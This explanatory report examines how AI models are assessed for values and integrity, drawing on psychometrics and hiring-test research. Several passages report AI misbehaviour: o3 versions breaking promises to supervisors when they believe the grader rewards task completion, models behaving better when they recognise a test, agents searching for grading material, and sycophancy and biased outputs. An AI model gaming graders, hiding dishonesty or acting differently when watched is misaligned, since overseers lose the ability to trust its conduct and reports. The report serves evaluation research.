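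A vendor could use matched pairs to test whether a model puts honesty above kindness. Matched pairs would be less useful for detecting a dishonest model, because few statements that admit dishonesty sound as good as the alternative. Indirect questions may work better for that. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, reports that models avoid claiming less desirable values such as hedonism when asked directly, but reveal them in response to indirect prompts about particular situations.

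### Questionnaires and real queries

*Established Psychometric vs. Ecologically Valid Questionnaires* (Choi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared standard questionnaires with questions closer to real use. Ten models took two questionnaires on Schwartz's ten values and two on the Big Five. They also took Value Portrait, a set of 520 items based on 104 real queries to chatbots, advice columns and online forums. In one item, someone whose future father-in-law is seriously ill asks about wedding etiquette. The suggested reply is to cancel the wedding for now, and the model rates how closely this matches its own thoughts.

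Value Portrait links items to values using data from 46 people, who rated the replies in the same way and filled in a values questionnaire. People who agreed with cancelling the wedding tended to value conformity, so that item counts towards conformity.

The 40-item values questionnaire and Value Portrait gave different profiles. Models' scores for a given value differed by an average of 0.74 points on a six-point scale. The ranking of the values was often similar (a correlation of 0.91 for GPT-4o), mainly because universalism and benevolence ranked high on both. For most models, the personality traits came in a noticeably different order.

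Models also looked more consistent on the two values questionnaires than on Value Portrait. Across the ten models, answers to items about the same value correlated at 0.44 and 0.49 on average for the questionnaires, compared with 0.22 for Value Portrait. When Choi and colleagues asked the models which value each item measured, the models were right 89 and 95 per cent of the time for the questionnaires but only 20 per cent for Value Portrait. The researchers suggest that models answer questionnaires consistently because they recognise the value and give the expected answer. For the Big Five, models again recognised what the questionnaire items measured much more often, but their consistency on the longer questionnaire was only slightly higher than on Value Portrait (0.35 against 0.31).

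Choi and colleagues also had models play heroes such as Gandhi and villains such as Voldemort. On the questionnaires, villains scored higher on power and heroes on benevolence, as one would expect. On Value Portrait, heroes scored higher on every value, including power. When models played people of different ages, the gap in scores between someone aged 20 to 39 and someone over 80 averaged about 1.3 points on the values questionnaires and 0.59 on Value Portrait. Among real Europeans, the gap was 0.50. A vendor that used a questionnaire to check a model for age stereotypes would therefore overstate them.

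The evidence that recognition causes the consistency is weaker than these figures suggest. If recognition were the cause, models should be most consistent on the values they recognise best. Across the ten values, the correlation between recognition and consistency is about −0.02, calculated from the published figures for the 40-item questionnaire. It rises to 0.36 excluding the value "stimulation", which models always recognised but answered inconsistently, perhaps because safety training makes their answers more cautious on items about taking risks.

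Some of the labels in Value Portrait may also be wrong. The paper linked an item to a value if the two correlated at more than 0.3 among the 46 people. With 520 items and ten values, roughly 110 pairs would pass by chance even if no item were related to any value. Wrong labels would make models look less consistent and worse at recognising the value. The study is still good evidence that questionnaire profiles may not carry over to realistic questions, but weaker evidence about why.

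### When a model follows its grader

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is probably testing it. A model may also have beliefs about its grader, the person or program that scores its answers. Developers train models by rewarding the answers graders score highly, so a model can learn to aim for the grader's approval instead of the conduct the grader is meant to check. If the grader rewards honesty, a model that aims for approval behaves the same way as one that aims for honesty.

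Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell whether a model's behaviour follows what its grader rewards or what its developers want. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI leaders who insisted on honesty. The other copy's documents described a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who insisted on finishing the task at all costs.

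Both copies then did a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. To complete the task, it had to break the promise. The table shows how often it did.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second task, where the model could falsify reports. They also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of tasks, later versions followed the grader more than earlier ones did, though the trend was weak or uncertain in some sets.

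The researchers instilled the beliefs through training because a model that reads about a grader's preference in its prompt may treat it as a trap. In one example, GPT-5.5 decided that the contrast between grader and user was a test and wrote the code that users preferred. A vendor that simply asks models whose wishes they would follow could also get answers shaped by the model's belief that it is being tested.

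These were experimental versions with implanted beliefs, so the percentages don't apply to the models that companies buy, but they show how a values assessment could go wrong. If a vendor's test makes it obvious that honesty earns marks, the vendor might see a rate near 9 per cent, while a buyer who rewards finished tasks might see one near 87 per cent. Reading a model's written reasoning won't always reveal the problem, because Anthropic has found signs of grader awareness in training episodes where Claude Opus 4.8 wrote nothing about grading.

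Hollenbeck's argument about Disney is somewhat persuasive here. A model that can work out what graders reward probably knows what honest conduct looks like, and that knowledge may be enough if the buyer keeps checking the model's work. But many buyers want an assessment so that they can check less.

### Leaked items and training on the test

A developer can raise a model's score for admitting mistakes by training it to do so in many kinds of task, or by training it on the vendor's own items. The buyer probably benefits only from the broader training, and even training that looks broad can fail to help. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against a bad behaviour may only teach a model what graders reward in that setting.

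Items can also enter the training data by accident if the vendor publishes them or people discuss them online. Rewording them is not a reliable fix, because a model may recognise the type of question as well as its exact wording. GPT-4's bias was about as strong on paraphrased items as on the originals.

A developer can fit a model to a test without seeing any of its items. Suppose the developer submits 20 equally good versions of a model and releases the one with the highest score. With a standard error of 4.5 points, as in the earlier example, the highest score will be about 8 points too high on average. If the vendor retests that version on new items, most of the advantage will disappear.

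### Keeping items secret, and checking whether it worked

Secret test items stop being useful once they leak. A vendor that tests a model through the developer's own service sends the developer every question, so the vendor needs either a contract that forbids the developer from keeping the questions or a copy of the model on its own machines. Agents can also search the files around them. Some versions of o3 looked for the grading material in up to a third of runs on certain tasks, so vendors should store answers and scoring scripts where the agent can't access them.

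Replacing items regularly limits the damage from a leak, but the new items may be easier or harder than the old ones, so the vendor has to run some of the same models on both sets before it can compare this year's scores with last year's. Keeping items secret prevents outside experts from judging their quality. A vendor can partly solve this by publishing items when it retires them.

Parallel forms allow a direct check for training on the test. Suppose a vendor writes 400 scenarios, publishes a random half and keeps the rest unseen. A model passes 184 of the 200 public scenarios (92 per cent) and 164 of the 200 unseen ones (82 per cent). If p₁ and p₂ are the pass rates and n is the number of scenarios in each form, then

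standard error of the gap = √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n] = √[(0.92 × 0.08 + 0.82 × 0.18) / 200] ≈ 0.033

At the 5 per cent level used earlier, measurement error could explain a gap of up to 1.96 standard errors, or about 6.5 points. The 10-point gap is larger than that, so it is a warning. With 50 scenarios in each form, the threshold would be 13 points, and a 10-point gap could easily be due to chance.

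The vendor should run both forms at the same time, with the same judge and system prompt. Without the random split, the public form might just be easier. A vendor that wrote its forms at different times can compare results with older models whose training ended before the public items came out. If those models also score 6 points higher on the public form, easier items probably explain 6 of the 10 points.

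A gap is a reason to investigate and doesn't prove that anyone cheated. Among 20 models with no exposure to the items, about one would cross the threshold in either direction by chance. The vendor should repeat the check with new items before it accuses a developer.

Even if the model does equally well on both forms, it may have recognised both as tests. To check for this, the vendor needs a third score from matched tasks in real use. The pass rates below are invented.

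| Public form | Unseen form | Matched real tasks | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 82% | 81% | The model learned the public items |
| 92% | 91% | 78% | The model behaves better when it recognises a test |
| 92% | 91% | 90% | No sign of either problem |

Deployment records can supply the third score, and they are the main evidence on whether a test predicts conduct. But they contain only the mistakes that somebody noticed, so a model may look better in them than it is. Real tasks may also be easier or harder than the test's, so the vendor has to match them carefully. A model in a closely monitored deployment might also mistake ordinary work for a test.

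A vendor without such records can build its scenarios from real requests. Value Portrait uses real queries, but it asks the model to rate how closely a reply matches its own thoughts, which customers don't ask a chatbot to do. A better test gives the model the request and scores what it does. Serious ethical conflicts are rare in ordinary requests, so the vendor will have to add some, and the model may recognise the test from these additions.

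To check whether a model can recognise its scenarios as tests, the vendor can mix them with real conversations and ask the model which are tests. If the model labels 70 per cent of the scenarios and 5 per cent of the real conversations as tests, the scenarios are easy to spot. If the figures are 70 and 65, the model is labelling most conversations as tests whether or not they are. A model that spots a test when asked might not have considered it unprompted, so this measures how recognisable the scenarios are, not how often recognition changes the model's behaviour.

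An easier check is to run the test with and without a line in the prompt announcing an ethics assessment. If the announcement raises the score, the score depends partly on recognition. If the score doesn't change, recognising a test may not affect the model's answers, or the model may have recognised the test without the announcement. Okada and colleagues recommend that researchers publish this kind of sensitivity alongside the profile.

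These checks are hard to interpret unless the buyer knows what the developer saw beforehand. The vendor should publish which items the developer could access and when, whether it trained on them or on similar ones, and how many versions of the model it submitted. The developer may not know everything its training data contained, so the vendor should also state whether anyone searched the data for the items or whether it is relying only on the developer's word.

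## Whether the score predicts behaviour in use

A test can fail to help a buyer predict how a model will behave in use, even if its scores are repeatable, it measures roughly what it is meant to, and it is hard to game. To check whether it helps, someone has to compare models' scores with their behaviour in use. Psychologists have done this with hiring tests for decades, and researchers have recently begun to do it with AI models.

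### Testing before use or during it

In a predictive study, an employer tests applicants, hires some of them and later collects records of how they perform. In a concurrent study, the employer tests its current staff and compares their scores with performance records from about the same time. Concurrent studies are quicker, and they make up about 80 per cent of the studies in meta-analyses of hiring tests, according to *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). But current staff already have the job, so they may try less hard than applicants and have less reason to fake.

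A vendor of AI assessments can use either design. For a predictive study, it might score 20 models in January and have buyers log the models' conduct until June. The buyers have to keep the same version of each model throughout. They shouldn't see the scores, because they might watch the low scorers more closely and find more faults in them. That would make the test look better than it is. A concurrent study of models already in use avoids the wait, which is useful when a developer may replace a model within months.

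Training a model for the test is roughly equivalent to a person faking answers. Developers have little reason to do this while nobody asks about the test, but they may start once buyers demand high scores. A vendor that validated its test before launch should therefore repeat the study afterwards.

Either design needs many models. With 20 models, an observed correlation of 0.30 is compatible with a true value from about −0.16 to 0.66. With 100, the range is still 0.11 to 0.47. Five versions of one developer's model probably behave alike, so they give less information than five unrelated models.

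### Correcting a correlation

Suppose an integrity test correlates at 0.20 with supervisors' ratings of the people a company hired. This may understate how well the test predicts their conduct, because supervisors make mistakes. If r_yy is the reliability of the ratings, psychologists correct for the mistakes by dividing:

r₁ = r / √r_yy = 0.20 / √0.60 ≈ 0.26

The company may also have used the test to choose whom to hire. In that case, nearly everyone in the study has a high score, and a narrow range of scores lowers the correlation. Psychologists call this range restriction. If U is the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among those hired, here 1.5, the corrected figure is

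r₂ = U × r₁ / √(1 + r₁²(U² − 1)) ≈ 0.37

This formula assumes that the company hired people on the test alone, which Sackett and colleagues consider very rare. Other formulas cover more complicated cases, but they also need U, and a wrong value for it can make the result very inaccurate. If the people hired had varied as much as the applicants, the right answer would have been 0.26.

Correcting for unreliable ratings is reasonable in principle, because an employer cares about performance and not about one supervisor's opinion of it. The result can look odd, though, because less reliable ratings lead to a larger correction. Sackett and colleagues first estimated the validity of assessment centres, where candidates work through simulated tasks, at 0.29. They raised this to 0.33 after another meta-analysis found that ratings of managers were less reliable than they had assumed (0.46 instead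 of 0.60), although the data on assessment centres had not changed. They advise averaging reliability estimates that are equally credible, and advise against correcting for range restriction without good information on the spread of scores.

Vendors could easily misuse the second correction. A vendor might find a correlation of 0.20 among leading models and then correct it to match the spread of scores across all models on the market, including tiny ones that no buyer is considering. The uncorrected figure is closer to what a buyer choosing among leading models needs, because those models' scores vary less. Sackett and colleagues are similarly sceptical of using the spread of scores in the general population to estimate the spread among a company's applicants.

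### How well personality tests predict job performance

The two meta-analyses that revived personality testing in 1991 relied on corrected correlations. The uncorrected correlations were small and remained so, as the editors' reply to their critics shows. The table gives average correlations with job performance from three meta-analyses, as summarised by Morgeson and colleagues. The first is one of the two from 1991.

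| Trait | 1991 | 1997 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Extraversion | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Agreeableness | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Emotional stability | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Openness | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

In the panel discussion that Morgeson and colleagues published, Neal Schmitt pointed out that the average validity in Guion and Gottier's discouraging 1965 review was 0.09. The best figure 26 years later was 0.13, so most of the new optimism came from the corrections. Michael Campion compared 12 meta-analyses of personality tests and found a median of 0.10 before correction and 0.18 after it. For tests of cognitive ability, the medians were 0.20 before correction and 0.40 after it.

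Schmitt objected that employers use observed scores, not corrected ones. This is a strong objection to correcting for errors in the test itself, as personality researchers commonly did, because employers must act on scores that contain those errors. It is a weaker objection to correcting for errors in the supervisors' ratings, and the editors accept that correction in principle.

Ones and colleagues, replying to the panel, argued that employers should judge the five traits together. All five together had a corrected correlation of 0.23 with overall performance, but the editors noticed that conscientiousness alone also reached 0.23. Tett and Christiansen, who replied separately, made the more promising argument that a trait can help in one job and hurt in another, so averaging across jobs cancels out real relations. They recommended choosing traits to suit the job, and measuring narrower ones.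 The editors agreed that this might work if researchers name the traits before seeing the results, but thought there was little evidence for it yet. Personality scores also overlap very little with cognitive ability, so even a weak personality test can add some predictive value to a set of other tests.

In 2022 Sackett and colleagues found that earlier researchers had overcorrected the validities of hiring tests in general. Those researchers had usually taken their information about range restriction from predictive studies, where it can be severe, and applied the same large correction to concurrent studies, whose participants had nearly always been hired on grounds other than the test. Sackett and colleagues calculated that range restriction has little effect in such a study unless those other grounds correlate with the test at about 0.70 or more. Different kinds of hiring test almost always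 correlate with each other at less than 0.50.

Their revised estimates are mostly lower, and some also reflect newer data. The last column of the table gives the value that validity should exceed in about nine out of ten settings.

| Predictor | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Exceeded in 90% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Work samples | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
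| Cognitive ability tests | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Integrity tests | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Unstructured interviews | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |

The psychologists Oh, Le and Roth dispute the revision, arguing that range restriction can matter in concurrent studies too. Sackett and colleagues agree that it can, but find it implausible that it did in the average study. Researchers can check whether it mattered in a concurrent study if the study reports the spread of its scores. The dispute is mainly about cognitive ability, and personality traits are fairly weak predictors by either side's figures.

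The last column may be the most useful for a buyer. Integrity tests have a respectable average validity, although they predicted what people admitted about themselves better than what outside records showed. But an employer that bought a test because of that average could find that it predicted almost nothing in its own company. An AI vendor that reports one average validity across all its customers should also report how much validity varied between them.

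### What a correlation of 0.15 is worth

The strongest correlation in the table of uncorrected figures is 0.15, for conscientiousness, which therefore accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in job performance (0.15² = 0.0225). We can also judge the size of this correlation by splitting both measures at the median. Without the test, someone has a 50 per cent chance of being in the better-performing half. For people in the top half of the test scores, a common shortcut adds half of r, which raises that chance to roughly 57 per cent. The shortcut is exact only if r was calculated after the split. For scores that follow bell curves, the formula used earlier for Myers-Briggs letters, ½ + arcsin(r)/π, gives 55 per cent.

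The same calculation works for AI models. The table also shows, in standard deviations, the average gain in conduct from choosing the top scorer out of ten models instead of choosing one at random.

| r | Variation explained | Chance that a top-half scorer behaves better than the median | Gain from choosing the top scorer of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2% | 55% | 0.23 SD |
| 0.31 | 10% | 60% | 0.48 SD |
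| 0.42 | 18% | 64% | 0.65 SD |

An employer that hires a thousand people a year using a test with a validity of 0.15 will get a somewhat better workforce, because good and bad luck even out over that many choices. The same validity is a riskier basis for choosing an AI model, because most buyers choose only one or two, too few for luck to even out, and the model they choose then handles every task.

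### What models say and what they do

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models three questionnaires written for people, which measure sexism, racism towards Black Americans, and the five moral foundations. Fifteen were open models of very different sizes, and the other two were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers asked each question in a separate conversation and ran every questionnaire five times.

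Rewording the questionnaires changed most models' answers about as much as it changed those of 144 people who answered both versions. But reversing the order of the answer options made many models much less consistent. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19 per cent of its answers on the sexism questionnaire. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, kept none on the racism questionnaire, as would happen if it always chose the option in the same position.

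Scores on the questionnaires were related to each other roughly as they are in people. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a rank correlation of 0.47). Models that scored higher on respect for authority tended to score higher on benevolent sexism, the belief that women are pure and need men's protection (0.43). Those that scored higher on concern for fairness tended to score lower on hostility towards women (−0.37). These results are encouraging but not firm, because none reaches the correlation of about 0.48 that the usual significance test requires with 17 models. A vendor could still present them as convergent evidence.

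Jung and colleagues then gave the models ordinary tasks that should bring out the same attitudes.

| Questionnaire | Task | Measure of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism | Write reference letters for 24 women and 24 men with matching ages and occupations | How much more often stereotyped words appear for the expected sex |
| Racism | Recommend neighbourhoods in ten US cities to people who say they are white or Black | How much better off the neighbourhoods are that the model recommends to white people |
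| Moral foundations | Advise on 227 dilemmas, such as whether to keep a boss's secret from colleagues | How often the advice follows each foundation |

One model couldn't follow the task instructions, which left 16 models. For sexism and racism, the correlations between questionnaire and behaviour were negative, ranging from weak to strong. For the moral foundations, they were negative or weakly positive. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low for sexism on the questionnaire but highest of the 16 models in its reference letters. A buyer who used the questionnaires to avoid a biased model could have chosen one of the most biased.

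The researchers suggest that blunt statements such as "Women are too easily offended" trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter doesn't. This would explain why the questionnaires failed, but not why the correlations were negative. Problems with the tasks may be part of the reason.

The reference letters are scored with a published list of "communal" words, which count as stereotypically female. The list includes "her" and "him" but not "his", so "her work" adds to the count and "his work" does not. Two letters that differed only in the name and pronouns would look sexist, and a model that uses more pronouns would look worse. Chance variation is a smaller problem, because the reliability of the sexism scores over five runs is roughly 0.8, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

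The housing task has a different weakness, because a model can steer white people towards prosperous neighbourhoods only if it knows which ones they are. Gemma 3 1B showed almost no difference between white and Black users (0.01 on the researchers' index), while Qwen 2.5 72B showed the largest (3.21). Within each family, larger models tended to steer people more and to score as less racist on the questionnaire. The steering is real and harmful whatever its cause, but capability could explain why it correlates negatively with racism on the questionnaire. A more capable model may know more about neighbourhoods and also be better at recognising an offensive statement.

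With only 16 models, a correlation also has to reach about 0.50 in either direction to be statistically significant. The study is therefore good evidence against choosing a model by these questionnaires, but weaker evidence that low scores are a warning sign. Agreement between questionnaires isn't enough either, since the scores fitted the theory but didn't predict behaviour.

### Broad traits and specific intentions

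Personality questionnaires have predicted behaviour no better. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models questionnaires on the Big Five and on self-regulation. In separate conversations, the models did tasks borrowed from psychology: gambling on turning over cards, matching words with social groups, stating their confidence in factual answers, and responding to a user who disagreed with their view of a moral dilemma.

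For each trait and task, the researchers checked whether the trait score and the model's behaviour were related in the same direction as in people. Only about 24 per cent of the relations were statistically significant, and 52 per cent of those ran in the expected direction, where chance would give 50 per cent. Larger models did somewhat better. Across all relations, significant or not, 82 per cent ran in the expected direction for Qwen3 235B, the only model clearly above chance, and 68 per cent for GPT-4o.

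Han and colleagues also told the models to be agreeable. The models then described themselves as much more agreeable, but the instruction had little or no consistent effect on how often they gave in to the user. A company that customises its assistant's character and checks the result with a questionnaire could therefore think it had changed the assistant's behaviour when it had mostly changed how the assistant describes itself.

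The Big Five may be an unfair choice, because these traits rarely correlate above 0.20 with specific behaviours in people either. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), a later study by several of the same researchers, compared the Big Five with questions based on the theory of planned behaviour. In this theory, a person's attitude to an act, the views of others and a sense of control over the act shape an intention, which leads to the act. The questions therefore name a specific act and setting. For example, they ask whether a model intends to turn over cards carefully in this game, rather than whether it is cautious. In people, such intentions correlate at about 0.47 with behaviour.

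Eleven models answered both kinds of question and did four tasks like those in the earlier study. The table gives the average correlations for the most relevant specific questions.

| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence in its answers | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Giving in to the user's opinion (sycophancy) | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in the card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
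| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Within one conversation, the combined correlation for honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking was 0.40, close to the human figure. For the Big Five, the best correlations on these three tasks were 0.06 to 0.07, and none was distinguishable from zero.

The separate conversations are closer to a vendor's situation, because a buyer's customers don't begin by giving the model a questionnaire. In these conversations, self-reports were still related to behaviour for honesty, but not for sycophancy. Kocielnik and colleagues traced the difference to the behaviour rather than the self-reports. Behaviour with the questionnaire in the conversation correlated with behaviour without it at 0.98 for implicit bias, 0.45 for honesty and −0.02 for sycophancy. For sycophancy, the questionnaire had apparently acted as a prompt, so a model that had just endorsed a policy went on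 to follow it. A vendor that asks about intentions and tests behaviour in the same conversation may be measuring the effect of its own questions.

The result for implicit bias is stable, but it is the opposite of what a buyer would expect from the models' stated intentions. Models linked groups with stereotypes more under the settings where they expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias. The researchers consider this consistent with theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias can show a similar reversal.

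Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku (0.65) and Llama 3.3 70B (0.66), kept a clearly positive relation across conversations when the researchers combined the tasks. Qwen3 235B, the best performer in the earlier study, fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Assigning characters to the models made their self-reports steadier but didn't restore the relation for any model that had lost it.

In both studies, the researchers also looked for relations between scores and behaviour within each model, by varying its system prompt, randomness setting and random seed. The studies therefore don't show whether models with higher scores behave better than others. Jung and colleagues compared models and found weak or negative relations.

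### Why specific questions predict better

A single act has many causes. For example, whether a model gives in to a user depends on the topic, the user's tone, how sure the model is and any general agreeableness it has. A question about giving in to a user in that specific setting can pick up most of these causes, rather than agreeableness alone. *Revisiting predictor criterion construct congruence* (2023) treats the match between what a test measures and what the criterion measures as a key factor in prediction.

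Research on hiring fits this explanation. In Sackett and colleagues' estimates, the best predictors are specific to the job, such as structured interviews and tests of job knowledge. Personality questions also predict better when they ask about behaviour at work instead of in general. Their validity rises from 0.09 to 0.23 for emotional stability, from 0.11 to 0.21 for extraversion, and from 0.21 to 0.25 for conscientiousness.

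Broad tests have a reasonable defence, which is that researchers should compare them with broad outcomes. Suppose a general trait correlates at 0.30 with each of k behaviours, and that the behaviours have nothing else in common. A perfect measure of the trait would then correlate with the average of all k behaviours at

r = 0.30√k / √(1 + (k − 1) × 0.30²)

If a trait has a correlation of 0.30 with each single behaviour, its correlation with the average of 20 behaviours is about 0.82, because the behaviours' other causes largely cancel out. Han and colleagues and Kocielnik and colleagues looked at one behaviour at a time, so they may have underestimated how well a broad questionnaire could predict a model's overall record. But averaging helps much less when the trait is barely related to any of the behaviours. If the correlation with each behaviour is 0.06, the correlation with the average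 of 20 is only about 0.26.

A vendor selling a general integrity score should therefore compare it with conduct across many kinds of work. A buyer with one use in mind will usually do better with a test of that use, though it costs more to develop and may be weak evidence about other uses. Sackett and colleagues describe the same trade-off for employers choosing between a custom-built selection system and an off-the-shelf one.

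### Choosing what to predict

All these correlations depend on the criterion, which employers have often chosen for convenience. Murphy, in *Interpreting validity evidence*, points out that researchers usually compare tests with supervisors' ratings, although it is uncertain how well those ratings reflect people's effectiveness. He adds that two organisations with identical jobs can get different validities from the same tests if they define good performance differently. For example, one shop may want an AI agent that never grants an improper refund, while another may care more about refunding honest customers quickly. An agent that refuses most requests would look good to the first shop and bad to the second, so an integrity score could predict good conduct in one and not in the other.

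The easiest criterion to collect is a set of held-out behavioural tests, which are tasks the vendor didn't use to build the assessment. Every model can do the same tasks, and the vendor can repeat them until the results are reliable. But a model may recognise that these tasks are tests. Jung and colleagues' models wrote reference letters for researchers, not for customers, so even that study didn't measure conduct in deployment.

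Deployment transcripts are more direct evidence of how the model behaves in use. The buyer can draw a random sample of real conversations or agent logs, remove anything that identifies the model, and have people grade them without seeing the assessment scores. At least two people should grade each transcript, because the first correction uses the agreement between graders as its measure of reliability.

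Transcripts can also mislead if the models handle different kinds of requests. A company might use its most trusted model for angry customers and a cheaper one for questions about opening hours. The trusted model would then have more chances to fail, and even a good test's scores could correlate negatively with good behaviour in use. The simplest solution is to assign incoming requests to models at random during the study, though this isn't always acceptable for sensitive cases. Buyers who can't share transcripts for privacy reasons could grade them internally and give the vendor only the results.

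Incident records cover the failures that buyers worry about most, such as an agent that deletes files or pays the wrong person. They contain only what somebody noticed and reported. Suppose two buyers each run 10,000 tasks, with these invented results:

| | Actual incidents | Share detected | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, closely monitored | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| Model B, loosely monitored | 20 | 30% | 6 |

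Model B causes twice as many incidents as model A but has the better record. If the vendor's test correctly ranked model A higher, these records would make the test look wrong. A buyer can estimate the share of incidents that reviewers detect by planting known faults in a safe copy of the system's logs and counting how many they find, although real faults may be harder to spot. The buyer also has to record how many tasks each model performs, because a heavily used model will have more incidents than a rarely used one even if it is safer.

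Reviewers then have to decide which incidents reflect on the model. If an agent pays the wrong person because the company's database contained the wrong account number, the payment is weak evidence about the agent's integrity, but if the agent noticed the mismatch and hid it, an integrity test should predict that behaviour. Reviewers should classify incidents by a written rule, before they know how the models scored.

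## From a score to a pass or fail: error rates and rare failures

A test can predict conduct fairly well and still give many wrong verdicts. To turn scores into verdicts, someone must choose a cut score, the lowest score that passes. A false positive is a fit candidate the test flags as unfit, and a false negative is an unfit candidate who passes. The number of each depends partly on the base rate, the share of candidates who are unfit.

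Suppose that 50 of 1,000 candidates are unfit, a base rate of 5 per cent, and the rest are fit, and that the test correctly classifies 80 per cent of each group.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfit | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Fit | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 230 people the test flags (17 per cent) are unfit, so it flags most of them wrongly. But only 10 of the 770 who pass (1.3 per cent) are unfit, so an employer that hires from this group cuts its share of unfit staff by about three-quarters. A critic concerned with the people who fail and a defender concerned with the employer can therefore both be right about the same test.

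They may also be assuming different alternatives. If the employer has work for all 1,000 candidates, hiring everyone would produce 50 mistakes and following the test would produce 200. If it has only 770 jobs, it has to turn away 230 people anyway. Drawing lots would then turn away nearly 220 fit candidates, compared with 190 under the test. This comparison supports Martin and Terris's reply to Ben-Shakhar and Bar-Hillel, *Reemphasizing Martin and Terris's (1991a) "Predicting Infrequent Behavior"* (1994), which accepts that the objection to false positives has merit in some situations but considers it generally inappropriate in personnel selection.

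The same test looks much better when more of the candidates are unfit:

share of flagged candidates who are unfit = b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × (1 − c))

where b is the base rate, s the share of unfit candidates the test flags, and c the share of fit candidates it passes. With s and c at 0.80, the result is 4 per cent if one candidate in 100 is unfit and 80 per cent if half are. A vendor that tries out its test on equal numbers of good and bad models could therefore report that 80 per cent of its warnings were correct, even if most would be false alarms among the models a buyer is considering.

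Moving the cut score reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, a stricter cut that flags 48 of the 50 unfit candidates also flags about 500 fit ones. That is 8 fewer false negatives but some 310 more false positives, so the stricter cut is worthwhile only if passing an unfit candidate is at least 39 times as bad as failing a fit one. That is doubtful for a shop clerk but quite possible for an AI system. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of a regulator that considers an unsafe deployment a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay.

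### Honest applicants who failed

The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, reviewed five studies of integrity tests and theft in *The Use of Integrity Tests for Pre-Employment Screening* (1990). In the largest, an employer hired 3,790 people regardless of their scores and later found that 91 had been dishonest. The employer caught 75 of the 2,220 who had failed the test (3.4 per cent) and 16 of the 1,570 who had passed (1.0 per cent). People who passed were less than a third as likely to be caught, but about 97 per cent of those who failed were never caught.

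Across the five studies, 73 to 97 per cent of the people who failed the test were not caught stealing, while from under 1 to 6 per cent of those who passed were caught. Overall, the tests misclassified 18 to 63 per cent of people. The 73 and 18 per cent figures come from a study of only 61 people, 11 of whom failed. In the other four studies, at least 92 per cent of those who failed were not caught.

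These percentages are easy to mix up. One chapter of the OTA report states that the tests were right about "upwards of 94 percent" of the people they labelled as thieves. That figure actually applies to the people they labelled as honest, as the report's summary states.

Some of the people who failed were probably uncaught thieves, so the true error rate could be lower. But for even half of the failures in the largest study to be correct, that group would have to include more than 1,000 uncaught thieves, compared with the 75 who were caught. The studies also used cut scores chosen for research, which employers may not have used. The OTA thought the publishers' research was too weak to settle whether the tests work.

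Results looked different when the outcome was more common. A hotel company hired 169 applicants regardless of their scores, and about half later lost their jobs. Of the 53 who had failed the test, 37 lost their jobs, so 70 per cent of the warnings were "correct". However, 49 of the 116 who had passed also lost theirs, and people lose jobs for many reasons besides dishonesty.

Publishers answered that every selection method makes errors, and that their tests made fewer than interviews or credit checks. They added that employers who used the tests would have less dishonesty to deal with, even if many honest people were rejected. The tests may make fewer errors, but OTA found too little comparative research to tell. It also argued that errors by different methods do different harm. An interviewer who rejects someone doesn't usually label that person dishonest, and the next interviewer may disagree.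 But a reliable test that fails an honest person once is likely to fail them again at other employers. An honest AI model could have the same problem if most buyers relied on one vendor's test.

### One system and a million uses

A values audit often judges a single system that will then act millions of times, so the buyer needs to know how often it will fail. Evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). Even a one-in-a-billion failure probability can produce many failures with a billion people running agents, according to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026).

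Suppose a model gets through n independent trials without failing. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives an upper bound on the failure rate with 95 per cent confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

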